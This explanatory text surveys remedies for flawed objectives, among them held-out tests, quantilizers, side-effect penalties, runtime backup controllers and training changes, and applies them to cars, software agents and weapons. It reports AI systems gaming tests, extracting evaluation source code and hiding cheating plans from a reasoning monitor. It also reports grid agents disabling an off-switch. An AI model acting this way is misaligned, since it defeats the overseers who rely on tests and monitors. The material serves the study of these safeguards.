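A *held-out measure* checks the result but plays no part in training, planning or choosing between designs. The hidden tests in SpecBench, the coding benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, are an example. Every task comes with a reference program that passes both the visible and hidden tests, so an agent cannot fail because the hidden tests are impossible.

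*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) used hidden checks on programs that software editors rewrote over 12 generations to do the same work with fewer resources. In tasks that depended on consent, safety fell at first, then recovered after the fourth generation, when the routine checks expanded to all the public tests. The recovery was much stronger when the original editor kept making the changes than when each generation inherited its editor. Without the hidden checks, the researchers could have assumed that programs were better because they used fewer resources.

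A measure is no longer held out once a team uses it to choose what to release, because the team's choices are then part of the optimisation. Suppose a hidden test wrongly passes a bad version 5 percent of the time. If the team tests 20 bad versions and the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The measure must also be out of the system's reach, unlike the source code that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted during METR's evaluation. Someone also has to think of the measure in the first place. NAVSIM's score gave no weight to driving in the right direction until researchers looked for that omission.

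### Treating the objective as evidence

Most planners treat the written reward as a complete statement of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence. The robot receives the written reward, a model of the environment the designer had in mind, and a set of rewards the designer might have intended. It then estimates how likely each of these is, assuming that the designer chose a reward that worked well in that environment:

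$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V_r(\tilde{r})\big).$$

$\tilde{r}$ is the written reward and r is a possible intended one. $V_r(\tilde{r})$ is the value, measured by r, of the behaviour that $\tilde{r}$ produces in the designer's environment. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible r.

In one terrain experiment, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off grass where possible. Her map has only dirt and grass around the target, but the test map is 5 percent lava. Since her map has no lava, it gives no information about how she values lava. Large penalties, small penalties and even rewards for lava all fit what she wrote.

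The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose it considers three equally likely values for a lava cell, +10, 0 and −10, and loses 1 point for each step. A short route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, while a route around the lava takes eight. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes its average score would compare −5 with −8 and cross. A robot that plans for the worst case would compare −15 with −8 and go around.

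Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested robots without a lava detector. Each type of ground produced a pattern of 50 sensor readings, and the designer fitted her reward using only examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot entered lava on far fewer runs than one that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

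The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires a lot of computation and assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about cases it is unsure of.

More fundamentally, the method helps only with situations missing from the designer's environment. The CoastRunners lagoon was part of the course. If the designers had given the agent that course as the environment they had in mind, it would have treated its own circling in the lagoon as evidence of what they wanted.

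### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

A *quantilizer* starts with a *base distribution*, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction, q, of the distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

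*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a flawed reward that also shows how a quantilizer works. A language model can give three answers:

| Answer | Share of the base distribution | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximiser always gives answer C, the worst of the three. The top half of the distribution contains all of C's 2 percentage points and 48 of A's 49, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives C only 4 percent of the time.

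| Method | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Quantilizer, top half | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| Quantilizer, top tenth | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| Maximiser | 0.640 | 0.400 |

A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, or ten times as likely when q = 0.1. If harm cannot be negative, the expected harm is also at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

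*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea on a grid with one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each and a faulty tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. After a million steps, an ordinary learning agent was spending almost all its time on the faulty tile. The quantilizing agent observed a similar reward but earned a much higher true reward, although its results varied much more. The best threshold also depended on the number of good tiles, which a designer might not know.

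According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If harm requires three particular choices in a row, and each is ten times as likely as normal, the harm becomes up to 1,000 times as likely.

The base distribution also has to be reasonably safe. *When to use quantilization* assumes that a designer may forget some failures but not the mistakes they often make themselves. If people often speed and the objective rewards arriving early, a quantilizer will probably speed more often than they do.

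*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows a similar problem with another restricted form of optimisation. The starting policy had a true reward of about 0.31. The restricted optimiser raised this to 0.60 when the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs. When the proxy was badly wrong about outputs the starting policy could easily reach, the true reward fell to 0.04, although the proxy reward was 0.87.

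### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Designers can also let a system search freely but charge it for moving away from a policy they trust. *Correlated Proxies* analyses this method for a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is c under the trusted policy. Let G be the gain in the true reward over the trusted policy and P the gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations. Then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{c}\Big(P - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,D}\Big),$$

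where D measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the trusted policy's. If c is 0.8, P is 1 and D is 2.25, the true reward must improve by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If D rises to 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The researchers therefore trained agents to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of √D.

They also tried a penalty that compared only the actions chosen in each state. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three of Pan and colleagues' environments. They reversed Pan and colleagues' choice in the insulin task, so the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy favoured saving money.

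| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on visits improved on the trusted policy in all three environments. In the insulin task, an agent could give slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions would hardly change, but the patient's glucose would drift far outside the healthy range, and only a penalty on visits measures that drift directly.

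These results come from the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify because they could measure the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy would have to guess. The theory provides a recommended strength, but that strength depends on how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

The benefit also varied by task. The penalised agents achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the trusted policy in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic task, presumably because most of the improvement there required behaviour unlike the trusted policy's.

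### Penalties for side effects

*Attainable utility preservation* charges an agent for changing what it could achieve later. The designer writes the main reward R and adds other reward functions, which can be random. The agent learns how well it could do on each of them, and then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of type i that the agent could still collect after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose pushing a crate into a corner earns 1 point but reduces the average $Q_i$ from 10 to 6. With λ at 0.5, the penalty for the push is 2, so the agent does better by going around the crate, even without a rule about crates.

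*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested this in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing its own work and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests, and an agent with the full method and a perfect model of the world passed all five.

Small changes to the penalty caused new failures. One version compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. That agent earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to break because this reduced the penalty. Another version penalized only losses of ability. The agent with that penalty disabled the off-switch, since staying on was not a loss.

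In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. They scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which did not affect the main reward.

| Task | Reward compared with an ordinary agent | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
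| Create grey cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A simple penalty for any change from the starting state reduced side effects more than the main method did in two of the tasks where nothing else was moving. But where cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward under this simple penalty. When the researchers set the main method's penalty too high, the agent stopped moving. They also tested most agents on the same levels used in training, so the results give little evidence of how the agents would behave in new surroundings.

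*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that this method protects the agent's own options. Those options can be separate from people's interests. A delivery vehicle that blocks a driveway for ten minutes may lose none of its own options but make the resident miss a train.

Designers can instead name the people they want to protect. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do one another favours that damaged an absent team's work. A penalty for this damage reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so agents were safer partly because they helped less. Agents did better when they automatically received feedback about later errors caused by their changes, because they could keep helping and choose safer ways to do it.

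### A simple controller around a complex planner

*Runtime assurance* lets a complex planner drive until it is about to enter a state from which a simple backup controller could no longer prevent harm. The backup then takes over. Engineers may be unable to prove much about a large neural network, but they can often prove that a short braking program works under stated assumptions. Related methods include shielding and control barrier functions.

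Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road every 0.2 seconds, the car can travel another 3 metres between checks, so the backup must brake if a stationary obstacle is less than 25.5 metres ahead at any check. The proof that the car can stop in time does not depend on why the planner was driving towards the obstacle, so it covers a gamed objective as well as a software bug.

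The proof holds only if the sensors detect the obstacle and the braking estimate is right. If ice reduces braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 56 metres to stop, and the backup acts far too late.

In the Tempe crash, a backup system that braked for any solid object ahead would not have needed to classify Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, but it would also have braked for more false alarms.

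The backup protects only against the hazards in its specification. The car parked on the slip road keeps a safe distance from everything, so a collision monitor does not intervene. The monitor may also let a vehicle pass a stopped school bus with plenty of room, unless someone has added a rule about school buses and the sensors can detect the bus's signals.

Software agents can have similar guards. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose actions are hard to reverse. In the experiment with programs that editors rewrote over 12 generations, a guard prevented unauthorised actions, but some programs still failed to do work they were allowed to do.

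### Training language models to game less

According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, developers try to fix the problem during training by repairing the environment or the reward whenever a new exploit appears, giving judging models more detailed scoring rules, or adding text to the training prompts to influence which habits the model carries into other settings.

Repairing the reward addresses the cause most directly. Anthropic has said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code tailored to particular tests partly because its training had rewarded this. Yao and colleagues reduced hacking with a better reward, but such repairs depend on someone knowing what to look for.

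Penalising a model for showing signs of gaming can teach it to hide the gaming. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model, the monitor, checked its written reasoning for plans to cheat. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and optimised hard against it, the reasoning model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. Training on the written reasoning therefore made it less useful as a held-out measure of cheating.

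Training may also improve behaviour only in the settings it covers. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then behaved badly in other ways, including sabotage. After safety training on ordinary conversations, a model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in the coding tasks greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour but did not stop the cheating itself, so developers would still have to repair the tasks.

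Training may also fail to teach agents to ask the user for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that none of its trained agents learned to ask when a request did not make clear which contact the user meant. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that agents need examples of such questions.

Evaluators need a measure that does not depend on the model's own account of its behavior to tell whether training has removed gaming or hidden it. The impossible tasks by Zhong and colleagues provide one, because a model can pass them only by violating the specification.

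### Cars, software agents and weapons

A remedy that falls back on stopping the system works only if there is a state in which it can stop safely. Most other remedies require the system, or someone monitoring it, to observe the harm.

| System | What it can observe | Where it can stop safely |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Distances and speeds, usually well; other people's intentions, less well | Often at the roadside, but not in a motorway lane or on a level crossing |
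| Software agent | Its files, tools and test results; seldom the effects on other people | Usually anywhere, unless it has already sent, paid for or deleted something |
| Weapon | Signals, shapes and movement; seldom a person's legal status or a strike's wider effect | Holding fire is often possible, but may leave people undefended |

A backup controller suits a car because the main hazard is physical and the car can usually brake. A penalty for leaving a trusted policy also suits cars, because human drivers provide plenty of ordinary behaviour for comparison and rarely stop indefinitely on a slip road. Attainable utility preservation fits less well because it treats doing nothing as harmless, which is false for a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour.

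Held-out tests and narrow permissions are the obvious choices for a software agent. Developers can run the agent many times at little cost, and they can rehearse dangerous actions with simulated tools. ToolEmu, for example, uses a language model to imitate the tools' responses. Pausing for approval is also easy, but the developer has to know which actions require it. In the Australian gym case, a pause would have helped only if someone had marked the removal of a customer from the waiting list as hard to reverse.

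These methods are hardest to apply to weapons. Stress testing can expose some exploits, but the enemy chooses the conditions that matter most. A quantilizer based on officers' past plans might avoid strange attacks, but it would inherit the officers' common mistakes, and its risk could build up over many successive decisions. A general side-effect penalty conflicts with the task, since destroying a radar is meant to be irreversible.

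A guard can keep an aircraft inside its area and time window, but it cannot protect a clinic that its map omits and its sensors do not recognise. When the sensor data is unclear, the aircraft can hold fire and fly home, but if a ship's defensive gun holds fire, an incoming missile may hit the ship.
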